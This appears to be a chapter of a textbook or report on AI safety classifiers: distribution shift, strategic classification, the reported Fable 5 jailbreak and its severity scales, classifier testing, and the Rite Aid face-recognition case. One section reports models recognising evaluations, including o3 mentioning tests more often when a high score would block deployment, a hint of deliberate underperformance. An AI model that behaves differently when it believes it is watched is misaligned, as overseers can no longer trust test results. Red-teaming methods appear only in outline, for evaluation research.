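A partial answer helps more when more of the danger lies in the details it omits. If the partial answer about the lock did half as much harm as the full one, it would be the best option only between about 0.06% and 0.14%. Above that range the model should refuse, so a gate remains useful for subjects where even an outline gives an attacker much of what he needs.

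## Inputs that are new, and people who adapt to the classifier

A classifier can do well in testing and then make more mistakes after release, even if nobody has changed it. The mix of inputs may have shifted, some inputs may fit none of its categories, or people may have learned to shape their inputs to get the category they want. Each cause needs a different remedy, but counting errors isn't enough to identify the cause.

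### Three explanations for six misses

In the earlier example of a chat service, 20 of every 1,000 requests are harmful and the classifier catches 18. Some months later, reviewers find that it misses six harmful requests in every 1,000 instead of two. A widely reported cyberattack may have led three times as many people to ask for help with familiar kinds of attack. People may be asking about a kind of fraud that did not exist when the engineers wrote the policy text. Or some of the people the classifier used to stop may have reworded their requests.

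| What happened | Harmful requests | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| The mix changed | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| A new kind of request appeared | 24 | 18 | 6 |
| People reworded their requests | 20 | 14 | 6 |

The number of catches distinguishes these explanations, but only with a lot of data. A fall from 18 catches to 14 in a single batch could easily be chance, and someone has to read a large sample of the requests the system let through to find the misses. The causes can also occur together.

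If only the mix of requests has changed, the classifier still catches 90% of harmful ones. Engineers can correct its scores for the new base rate and reset the threshold without retraining it. This doesn't work for a new kind of fraud, because its score depends on chance resemblances to the training examples. The system needs to detect that the request is unfamiliar and abstain until someone decides how to treat such requests and labels some examples. New examples also help against rewording, but only until people adapt again. A more lasting remedy is to make adapting harder or less rewarding.

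### Why a classifier answers even when nothing fits

Many classifiers compute a raw score z for each category and convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

The probabilities always add up to 1, so they leave no room for "none of these". A car whose software has only the categories vehicle, pedestrian and bicycle might encounter a loose horse. Raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 would give a 94% probability that the horse is a vehicle. Scores of −6, −9 and −10 would give the same probability, because only the differences between the scores matter. The lower scores may reflect hardly any evidence for any category, but the formula discards that information.

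Chow's rule for abstaining doesn't catch this error. A system that decides whenever its confidence is at least 90% would still treat the horse as a vehicle, because its confidence is 94%. That figure is at best the probability that the object is a vehicle, assuming it belongs to one of the three categories. Adding an "other" category helps only if the classifier puts the horse in it.

Out-of-distribution detection adds a second score for how unusual an input is. One method measures how far the input's internal activations are from those of the training examples. Another uses the raw scores, before the softmax formula discards their overall level. The logarithm of the sum of their exponentials is about 4.1 for the higher set of scores and −5.9 for the lower one, so a threshold of 0 would accept the first and flag the second. This method works only if unfamiliar objects tend to get low raw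 scores, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee.

Because unfamiliar objects are rare, even a good detector of them may produce mostly false positives. A car that braked hard at every flag would be dangerous, but one that slowed slightly might be acceptable.

How well such a detector seems to work also depends on which unfamiliar inputs the testers choose. A classifier of dog breeds can probably recognise that a photograph of a galaxy is unusual, but a breed missing from its training data is much harder to detect. A harmless question in a rare dialect may look unusual and still get the right label. People who disguise a harmful request usually try to make it look ordinary, so detecting unfamiliar inputs works much less well against them than against inputs that happen to be new.

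### When people respond to the rule

Standard machine learning theory assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) points out that this assumption can fail when a classifier makes important decisions about people, because those who know something about the classifier may change their attributes to get a better result.

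"Strategic Classification" models people's adaptation to a classifier as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury chooses a classifier f. The Contestant starts with features x and may present different features y, at a cost c(x, y). The Contestant does so when the change would gain a favourable decision, worth g, at a cost below g. The Jury wants its decision on y to match the correct decision for the original x, so it has to choose f with the Contestant's response in mind.

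Suppose a lender scores applicants from 0 to 99, has one applicant at each score, and knows that those with a true score of 60 or more will repay. A loan is worth $1,050 to an applicant, and inflating the score costs $100 a point, so an applicant can profitably buy at most ten points.

If the lender approves everyone who presents a score of at least 60, the ten applicants with true scores from 50 to 59 inflate theirs, and the lender approves ten people who won't repay. It can correct this by raising the threshold to 70. Everyone with a true score from 60 to 69 can profitably inflate it enough to reach the new threshold, but nobody below 60 can.

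| Threshold and response | Unqualified people approved | Qualified people refused | Spent by qualified people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, nobody adapts | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| 60, everyone adapts when it pays | 10 | 0 | $0 |
| 70, everyone adapts when it pays | 0 | 0 | $5,500 |
| 70, nobody adapts | 0 | 10 | $0 |

The higher threshold restores perfect accuracy, but only because ten qualified applicants spend a total of $5,500 to look better than they are. Those who won't do this, or don't know that others do, lose their loans. The burden also depends on how much each person must pay to raise their score. A qualified applicant with a true score of 62 who has to pay $200 a point can afford only five points and would be refused, while a richer applicant with the same true score gets the loan.

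The model counts every change in features as manipulation, because the correct decision depends on the original features. This is right for an applicant who borrows money for a day to show a higher bank balance. But someone who pays off debts to raise a credit score may have become more likely to repay, and a lender has reason to encourage that.

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) discusses audit risk as another way to change the incentives. If the lender checks one applicant in five and fines anyone with an inflated score $5,000, inflating a score by any amount carries an expected fine of $1,000. Even one point then costs $1,100 in total, more than the loan is worth, so nobody inflates and the threshold can return to 60. However, the lender has to pay for the checks, and an audit that wrongly finds cheating seriously harms an honest applicant.

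The best threshold is easy to find when there is one score and the costs are known. Hardt and colleagues give efficient, nearly optimal algorithms for a broader class of "separable" costs, in which the cost of a change depends on the difference between a value for the new features and a value for the old ones. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) cites their proof that finding the best classifier is NP-hard in general. It adds that, if a widely held assumption in complexity theory is true, no efficient method can always find even a local optimum, meaning a classifier that no small change improves. These are worst-case results, so a particular lender may still find a good rule.

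Like the higher loan threshold, the wide safety margin around Fable 5 blocks many honest requests so that disguised harmful ones are less likely to get through. But an honest programmer usually doesn't know how to make a request look more harmless, and shouldn't have to learn. Anthropic also tries to make adapting harder. According to The Decoder's *US government forces Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, its strategy is to keep bypasses either narrow or expensive and to monitor use broadly so that it can shut down the ones that succeed. It keeps customer data for 30 days partly for this purpose, a policy it says has "real costs" in its relations with customers.

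### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Amazon researchers then found a way past its safeguards that got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. According to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also discussed the matter with US officials as part of a broader concern about what the most advanced models can do.

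On June 12, Anthropic received an export-control order barring all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company suspended both models for everyone that day.

Anthropic complied but objected that a narrow bypass was no reason to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by the leading companies. Before launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards without finding a universal bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour.

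The company's later tests support the view that this bypass did little harm. Anthropic reported that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agreed that the bypass was "minor" at most and called the government's response outsized, but acknowledged that it knew few of the specifics. The Decoder noted the irony that Anthropic, after months of warning how dangerous this class of model was, now had to argue that others could do the same things.

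But the government also had to consider that a bypass that yields harmless results once may yield dangerous ones for someone with more skill or patience. Officials knew that the underlying model was unusually good at cyberattacks. That was a reason to investigate quickly, but a weaker reason to cut off every user before giving the developer any details.

Anthropic trained a new classifier aimed at the reported behaviour, and the government lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic says that in the less than 1% of cases where the new classifier doesn't block the reported technique, the model's answer isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. It also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extremely strong. The new classifier flags more of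 programmers' harmless requests than the old one did.

The block rate of over 99% applies to a technique that Anthropic knew about when it trained the classifier. Strategic classification gives a reason to expect a lower rate against people who know that this technique no longer works and try something else. A provider also needs to notice users who keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, so this figure is only an illustration.

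### How serious is a bypass?

Anthropic argued that the episode showed there was no agreed way to judge when a bypass justifies action. On June 30 it proposed four criteria, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output significantly speeds up even experts |
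| Breadth | It works for a narrow target | It works for many different targets or tasks |
| Ease of use ("weaponization") | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it requires specialist knowledge | It is widely known and available online |

Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that a draft scale followed in early July. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic adds up the scores on the four criteria to get a provisional level. Assessors can raise that level but not lower it, for example if no quick fix exists or if the bypass becomes more dangerous when combined with another. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops at CJS-0, regardless of the other criteria.

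This rule largely determines the rating of a bypass that reaches only the safety margin. The margin contains harmless requests and some that Anthropic calls "low-risk dual use", such as finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find. A bypass that unlocks only these gives an attacker little or nothing new, so it should score at or near CJS-0 even if it is easy and widely known. Based on Anthropic's account, the June bypass would have received the same rating.

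A wide margin works as a buffer, because a bypass can defeat the classifier without reaching anything dangerous. But the rating of a bypass depends on what people have managed to do with it so far, so one that has reached only the margin deserves further testing before anyone dismisses it.

The rating also changes as other tools improve. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model find it then, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same bypass today would rate CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw. The lower rating makes sense for a flaw that people have mostly fixed. It is less reassuring if the baseline rises because another company has released a dangerous model with weak safeguards. A bypass of a well-guarded model would then rate CJS-0 even though the attacks it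 helps with are still harmful.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) called the criteria a solid foundation but objected that they ignore where the model is running. The same bypass matters far more in a model that can operate a company's systems by itself than in a customer-service chatbot. The article compares the proposal with CVSS, which rates software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. CVSS gave people a common language, but the US cybersecurity agency CISA stopped basing the government's repair mandates on it. Critics had long complained that CVSS didn't account for whether attackers were exploiting a flaw or could reach it.

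Resilient Cyber also questioned whether AI companies should own a scale that rates failures of their own products, and suggested moving the work to an independent body such as OWASP, a software-security organisation. Its author helped found OWASP's competing scoring project, but the conflict of interest he describes is real, because a developer that rates bypasses of its own products has a reason to find a low capability gain. Techzine similarly saw the proposal as an attempt by Anthropic to set the rules for the whole industry.

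Bypasses at the top of the scale already exist. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that a universal bypass led OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, and that research by one of its authors found tens to hundreds of universal bypasses in two of four leading models.

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic founded with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the framework scores a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on each of capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. Capability gain again matters most and limits how much the other scores can change the final rating. A zero means that companies should handle the bypass through their usual policies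 and security ratings, and the Forum stresses that it doesn't mean the bypass is harmless. Tom's Hardware found the framework "strikingly similar" to Anthropic's draft but could not confirm that Anthropic helped write it.

The Forum invited comments until December 21 and advised against relying on the framework in the meantime. Moving the scale to an industry body reduces Anthropic's control over it, but the companies behind that body still develop the models. The four factors also leave out what a model can access in a particular deployment. Kumari reports in *Explained* that Microsoft, one of the Forum's founders, says people should judge an incident by consequences such as unauthorised access rather than by the technique alone.

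## How such systems are tested

Testers of a classify-then-act system can check whether its labels are right, whether its actions are right, or whether the whole system does less harm than the alternative. To check labels, they need only a set of inputs and the correct category for each. To check actions, they have to follow each case to its outcome, since a car can recognise a school bus and still drive past it. To check harm, they need something to compare the system with, such as an older version, a human driver or no classifier at all. Public tests of safety classifiers mostly check labels, which takes much less work.

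### When the more accurate classifier does more harm

Suppose a chat service receives 10,000 requests. Ninety ask for help with small frauds, ten ask for help with attacks on hospital computers, and the rest are harmless. Blocking a harmless request does 1 unit of harm, helping with a fraud does 10, and helping with a hospital attack does 10,000. Two classifiers get these results:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
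|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests blocked | 50 | 200 |
| Frauds missed | 5 | 20 |
| Hospital attacks missed | 4 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 99.4% | 97.8% |
| Recall | 91% | 80% |
| Precision | 65% | 29% |
| Total harm | 40,100 | 400 |

Classifier A has better accuracy, recall and precision, but it does 100 times as much harm. Almost all of that harm comes from four of its 59 errors. All errors have equal weight in accuracy, and a missed hospital attack has the same weight in recall as a missed fraud. Testers can avoid this problem by reporting recall separately for each kind of harm, or by weighting each error by the harm it causes.

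The choice of comparison also matters. Answering every request would do 100,900 units of harm, so classifier A would prevent about 60% of it. A company that compared A only with having no classifier might be satisfied, although B would prevent more than 99% of the harm.

### What a clean result proves

Classifier B caught all ten requests about hospital attacks, but ten cases are too few to show that it would catch nearly all such requests. If a classifier misses a share p of cases, the probability that it misses none of n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for p gives

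p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

where the approximation works well for large n. A classifier with a miss rate above this value would get a clean result less than one time in 20, so testers can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is lower. For ten cases, the bound is 26%. No misses in 300 cases puts the miss rate below about 1%, and getting the bound down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases. A single miss among 300 raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

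The test cases have to be independent. If a team writes ten versions of each of 30 harmful requests, it has 300 test cases, but a classifier that catches one version of a request will probably catch most of the others. In the worst case, the test is equivalent to one with only 30 independent cases, and a result with no misses puts the miss rate below about 10%.

The bound also applies only to requests like those in the test. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" its test of harmful cyber requests, meaning that they flag nearly every request in it. This is a good sign for the kinds of harm the test covers, but a test with scores this high can't show whether the next version is better.

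### Testing against people who search for a weakness

Confidence bounds assume that test cases are drawn at random, but attackers look for the cases that the classifier misses. If a classifier misses five of 1,000 ways to word a harmful request, a test with 300 random draws has a 22% chance of finding no misses. An attacker who tries the wordings one after another will find a miss after about 170 attempts on average. The attacker can then reuse that wording and succeed every time, even though the classifier misses only 0.5% of random wordings.

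Classifiers can score much lower under attack. *TRACE* (2026) tested how well 18 safety classifiers judged prompts, reasoning and final answers under several kinds of attack. Under the most effective kind, one of the best classifiers had an F1 score of only 35% on final answers.

Companies pay skilled people to attack a system and record how long they take to succeed. Cunningham and colleagues report that testers of Anthropic's production classifiers needed 30 hours to find the only serious weakness. Testers of the older pair of classifiers had found four attacks that worked on all eight test questions, after an average of 27 hours by their own account. The only such attack on the single-exchange classifier took 100 hours.

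These hours roughly measure how much work it takes to find a weakness, which is more relevant to an attacker than the share of random requests that get through. Even if testers found weaknesses at a constant rate, one finding in 1,736 hours would be compatible with anything from one per 300 hours to one per 70,000. In practice, the rate changes as testers learn and share what they find, and it depends on their skill, tools and pay.

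For Fable 5.1, Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs, whose testers spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. They got no working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone and found no universal bypass. A clean result over 74 hours is strong evidence only against rates above about one weakness per 25 hours of testing. The testers reported 11 possible breaks, but Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that its policy allows the requests involved. If so, the classifier labeled all 11 correctly, though this does not show whether the answers would have helped an attacker.

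Automated attacks are easier to repeat. In another of Anthropic's tests, a language model plays the attacker and may call the guarded model up to 400 times. It can detect when a classifier has blocked it and can go back to an earlier point in the conversation. Each task has a goal that software can verify, so nobody has to judge whether an answer was detailed enough to be dangerous. Anthropic ran the test eight times per model and found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5. The fixed call limit makes it easier to compare models, but a person may well find attacks that the automated attacker misses.

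### Paired tests

A paired test compares a classifier's decisions on two inputs that differ in one respect. Testers can reword a request without changing the situation, for example by translating it, and check that the label stays the same. They can also place the same words in a different situation. "How much would be too much?" is harmless after a conversation about fertiliser for a fern, but not after one about putting sleeping pills in a flatmate's drink. A classifier that reads only the last message will give both cases the same label and so get one wrong.

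Comparing paired versions of the same request makes small differences easier to detect because it removes the variation between requests. Suppose a team translates 500 harmless English requests into Turkish. The classifier blocks 20 of them only in English and 45 only in Turkish, and treats the other 435 the same in both languages. The false-positive rate is then five percentage points higher in Turkish. If language made no difference, each of the 65 changed decisions would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would happen only about 0.3% of the time.

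*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) used this method on classifiers that check each step an AI agent takes, with the same steps translated into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic. No classifier with 12 billion parameters or more caught significantly fewer attacks in any of these languages, but several blocked more harmless steps, a problem that measuring only missed attacks would not have revealed. The share of harmless steps blocked rose most for Nemotron 3.5, by 4.7 percentage points in German, 4.1 in Turkish and 5.0 in Amharic. For smaller classifiers, this share changed less and in both directions.

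Exact pairs are rare in real traffic, so testers also compare matched sets. Fable 5.1's rules allow users to search for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to work from. Anthropic sampled both kinds of request from its monitoring and had a language model grade them. Fable 5.1 blocked fewer of the permitted requests than Fable 5 did. It also did slightly better than Opus 5, though Anthropic says that difference is probably noise. Sonnet 5 failed to block some of the requests involving compiled programs.

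XSTest, a public test, combines harmless prompts that sound dangerous with similar prompts that are harmful. *IndicGuard* (2026) reports that its model for Indian languages wrongly refused none of the harmless prompts but was right on only 58.57% of the harmful ones. A model that never refused anything would also score perfectly on the harmless prompts, so the two figures need to be read together.

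*BabelSafe* (2026), which compares safety classifiers across languages, highlights a low false-positive rate only if the classifier also catches at least half of the harmful inputs. Half is a low bar for a safety filter, but it excludes classifiers that have a low false-positive rate only because they rarely flag anything.

### Missed harm and wrongly blocked requests

Published false-positive rates range from nearly zero to almost 30%, partly because testers use very different harmless inputs. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) gives a rate of 0.06% for Llama Guard 3 on users' queries, averaged over five ordinary datasets. The classifier introduced in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) wrongly flagged 4% of harmless prompts with wording common in harmful ones. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a computer chip for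 running language models, reports rates on one set of harmless inputs of 9.8% for the larger of two classifiers from the chip's makers and between 17.8% and 29.2% for three competing classifiers.

A company can test its classifier on ordinary requests to estimate how often it will annoy users. Prompts that only sound dangerous show whether the classifier responds to meaning or just to alarming words, and they are closer to what a nurse or a security engineer might ask.

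When a classifier's false-positive rate is very low, labeling errors in the test data become important. The SingProbe paper warns that its "harmless" datasets may contain some harmful queries. If one query in 2,000 were harmful and the classifier correctly flagged it, that alone would produce an apparent false-positive rate of 0.05%, close to Llama Guard 3's 0.06%.

The result also depends on which harms a test includes, so a buyer who sees only one test can get the wrong impression of a classifier. *TRACE* found that the ShieldGemma classifiers had much higher false-positive rates than miss rates, so they blocked a lot of safe content. But in *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), the largest ShieldGemma model flagged only 6% of prompts asking for misinformation in English, most likely because its developers did not intend it to cover misinformation.

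ShieldGemma's results in the misinformation test also varied by language. It flagged 5% of the prompts in Turkish and Farsi, 2% in Nepali and none in Igbo. But it missed at least 94% of the prompts in every language, which matters more than these differences. *Exstill* found a larger gap between classifiers outside English. On prompts in French, Spanish, Portuguese, German and Chinese, Llama Guard 4 scored 56.3, while the other five classifiers scored between 83.4 and 88.3. The chip's makers ran this comparison, and two of the classifiers were their own.

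To estimate how often Fable 5.1 blocks the work of people who defend computer systems, Anthropic sampled security-related sessions from older Claude models and had a language model pick out those that were purely defensive. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Real sessions are better evidence than invented prompts, but the test won't detect an error if the model that picked the sessions misapplies the policy in the same way as the classifier.

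### Benchmarks when a fallback answers

When a classifier sends some test tasks to a fallback model, the score reflects the abilities of both models. Suppose the main model solves 80% of a benchmark's tasks and the fallback solves 50%. If the classifier diverts 60% of the tasks, regardless of their difficulty, the score will be 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 50% = 62%. If the system instead refuses those tasks and each refusal counts as a failure, the score will be 0.4 × 80% = 32%.

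At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 scored broadly on par with Mythos 5 where its classifiers did not fire, and similarly to Opus 4.8 where they did. Results also depended on how testers accessed the model. When a classifier fired, Anthropic's apps switched to another model by default but its developer service did not, so the same question could have received an answer in an app and a refusal through the developer service.

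Fable 5.1's classifiers fired consistently in every cybersecurity test Anthropic tried, so it performed almost identically to Opus 4.8. Anthropic therefore published no separate cybersecurity scores for Fable 5.1 and instead tested Mythos 5.1 with the safeguards off. Customers need the score with the safeguards on, but estimating how much damage a successful bypass could do requires the score without them.

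To interpret a score that combines answers from more than one model, testers need to know which model gave each answer. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing AI models, records this. The institute's *Fallbacks* explains that Inspect also counts the fallbacks from one model to another in each test item, including those in models that grade the answers. An AI agent may call a model dozens of times during one task, so two models can contribute to a single solution.

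If no fallback takes over, a refusal usually scores zero, and the score alone doesn't show whether the model refused the task or tried and failed. Inspect has an option that turns each refusal into an error, but by default the first error stops the whole evaluation, so testers who want to continue have to change that setting too. When a fallback does answer, the tester can tell that Opus 4.8 did the work, but not whether a biology or a cybersecurity classifier triggered the switch, because Anthropic's service doesn't report the category.

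When a fallback answers some of the test items, it is better to report the overall score, the share of items the fallback answered, and the main model's score on the rest. Classifiers tend to fire on the tasks that look most dangerous, which may also be harder or easier than average, so leaving those items out and reporting only the rest could skew the main model's score.

### Models that recognise tests

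A chat model can also classify its own situation as a test or real use. If it behaves differently in the two, tests may poorly predict how it behaves with users. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it classifies as real and in none that it classifies as tests. If it correctly classifies 90% of tests, testers will see misbehaviour in 0.1% of tests. If it also misclassifies 10% of real conversations as tests, it will misbehave in 0.9% of real conversations, nine times the rate seen in testing.

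In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that an early version of OpenAI's o3 mentioned being tested more often over one stage of its training, before any safety training. On tests of whether it behaved as its developers intended, the share of responses that mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, add that the share stayed at zero on tests of the model's abilities, so the model had not begun to call everything a test. In the released o3, such remarks affected how often the model misbehaved.

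In a paired test, researchers told the model in both versions that it was being evaluated. In the first version, a score above a threshold would prevent its deployment, and in the second, a score below that threshold would. Remarks about being tested became significantly more common during training only in the first version, where the model had a reason to do badly on purpose. How often a model mentions a test therefore depends on what is at stake as well as on how realistic the test looks.

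A fall in how often a model mentions graders or monitors in its reasoning is hard to interpret. In a scenario that tempts the model to falsify records, such reasoning fell from 54.9% of responses late in one training stage to 2.7% in the released o3, while misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Training may have made the model more honest or taught it not to write such thoughts down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they are still working on ways to distinguish the two.

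Research on the internal activations of other models suggests that when a model doesn't mention being tested, this is only weak evidence that it hasn't noticed. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) trained probes on the activations of six open models. In every model, the best probe distinguished test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen test prompt as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses gave no sign that the model knew it was being tested. Artificially strengthening the signal in four of the models could make them more likely to mention being tested. Test prompts also differ from real ones in subject and style, so the probes may partly detect those differences.

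Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, tested 12 models on 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about where a transcript came from. The models' AUROC for telling the two kinds apart ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones. This measures what a model can recognise when asked, which is probably more than it would notice by itself. It doesn't measure whether the model would act on what it recognised.

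These measurements have their own biases. Which model wrote a transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in the scores, because every model in the comparison rated text by Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like. Questions chosen to work well with one model could also lower another's AUROC by up to 0.08. Some of the models differ by less than that, so small gaps in the ranking are weak evidence of a real difference.

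Anthropic's findings on test awareness vary by model. During Claude Sonnet 4.5's training, the rate at which it mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80%, according to Li and colleagues' summary of its system card. In May 2026, Anthropic described signs of test awareness in Opus 4.8 that seemed to have only modest effects on its behaviour. A month later, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. In an audit of Mythos 5.1, mostly in English, the company found a rate in line with previous models.

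Models seem to reason about graders and monitors far less often in ordinary use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed such reasoning in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT responses. These figures include only reasoning the models wrote down, and the researchers warn that the two rates aren't comparable.

One remedy is to build tests from real conversations by removing the last answer and having the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages this way, but the differences caused by the original author remained. They recommend reporting how recognisable a test is alongside its results. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model's frequent references to being tested made the results unreliable.

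## Who supervises the classifier, and how errors are put right

Testing may show that a classifier blocks too many nurses' questions, but only someone with authority over the rules can change that. Companies easily lose track of who has this authority, because one team may write the categories, another may train the classifier and another may decide what happens when it flags a question.

### Decisions that need an owner

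Five decisions need a named owner and a written record:

| Decision | What the owner answers for | What the record should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | Whether one action suits everything in a category | The reason for each category, with examples on both sides of its boundary |
| Policy text | Whether the wording matches that purpose | Dated versions, who approved them, and disputed cases |
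| Threshold | False positives and false negatives together | The value, the test data behind it, and the assumed cost of each error |
| Action | What happens to people when the classifier fires or abstains | The action, the default, what users learn, and how they can object |
| Later changes | Whether a change causes new errors | What changed and why, test results before and after, and how to undo it |

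One person should be responsible for both missed misuse and false alarms. Someone responsible for only one has little reason to adjust the classifier's threshold to reduce the other. For example, someone whose only job is to stop misuse could leave the threshold too low even when false alarms annoy thousands of customers.

The owners also need to tell each other about changes. A cheaper fallback can justify a lower threshold, so the team that replaces the fallback model should tell whoever sets the threshold, even if the classifier stays the same. Waymo's trouble with school buses began when a new software release exposed a fault in an older rule. With a record of which rules depended on the changed software, engineers would have known what to retest.

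The system should log each decision, including the classifier version, score, threshold, category, action and any later correction. Engineers can then use the saved scores to count how many past decisions a new threshold would have changed, without rerunning the classifier. But the log can reveal a lot about users, so someone has to decide how long to keep it.

Companies publish some information about supervision and corrections. Anthropic says its Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision on how a new model's capabilities affect its published risk analysis. The June 11, 2026 entry in the Fable 5 system card's changelog lists the sections Anthropic revised after changing one of the model's safeguards, but it doesn't give the reason for the change or identify who approved it.

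### Face recognition at Rite Aid

Between 2012 and 2020, the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. In a court complaint, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2023) alleged that the company had failed to take reasonable steps to protect customers from the system's mistakes. Rite Aid settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so the details here are the FTC's account.

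The software compared camera pictures of customers with a database of at least tens of thousands of people. If a match's score passed a threshold that Rite Aid had chosen with its vendors, an employee received an alert with both pictures and an instruction. For most people in the database, the instruction was to approach them, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused. The alerts generally left out the score, so employees couldn't tell a borderline match from a strong one.

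Rite Aid had not measured how often the alerts were wrong, even during its pilot. It did not ask its first vendor for test results, and that vendor's contract disclaimed responsibility for any misidentification. Rite Aid later switched to a second vendor without asking for evidence of accuracy. An internal presentation arguing for expanding the programme named a single risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".

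The second system let employees record what happened after each alert, including whether it was a "bad match". Company policy required them to record an outcome for every alert, but between December 2019 and July 2020 they left about two thirds without one. They still recorded thousands of false positives.

Some errors were obvious without testing. One person's entry in Rite Aid's database set off more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 stores across the country. A store in the Bronx created another entry that set off more than 1,000 alerts between mid-May and July 2020, over 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded outcomes for fewer than 3% of these alerts, all of them bad matches, yet Rite Aid kept the entry active. A weekly list of the entries with the most alerts would have exposed both entries.

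The staff probably had time to check the alerts. The Bronx entry accounted for nearly 5% of all alerts in its period, which implies a total of roughly 20,000, or at most a few per store per day. An employee could have taken a minute to compare two photographs. But Rite Aid's training was supposed to last only one or two hours, the company rarely checked that anyone had taken it, and the materials contained little or nothing about false positives.

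Employees followed customers, searched them, ordered them out, accused them of theft in front of family or colleagues, and called the police. They stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. In another case, the system matched a Black woman with a picture that employees described as showing "a white lady with blonde hair". They called the police and asked her to leave before they realised the mistake.

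The FTC alleged that Black, Asian, Latino and women customers were especially likely to suffer such errors. About 80% of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with face recognition were in other areas. Alerts from stores in areas where the largest group was Black or Asian were also significantly more likely to have low scores, and low-scoring alerts were more often wrong. This evidence of unequal error rates is indirect because Rite Aid had never measured them.

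The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), which a federal court entered in February 2024, bans Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores for five years. The company also had to delete the pictures and any models or algorithms it had derived from them. Before it uses any other automated system that tracks or flags customers by their biometric data, it has to:

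- name a qualified employee who is responsible for the monitoring programme;
- test the system under realistic conditions before use and at least once a year, including for differences between demographic groups;
- record for each output any finding that it was wrong, and what employees did because of it;
- review the database at least monthly and remove samples linked to two or more wrong outputs;
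- notify people when it adds them to the database or takes harmful action against them, with limited exceptions for safety and security;
- investigate complaints, and confirm receipt within seven days.

Rite Aid must also stop using such a system if it lacks sound scientific evidence that the outputs are likely to be accurate. These duties bind only Rite Aid, but they cover most of what any operator of such a system should do.

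### How much people can review

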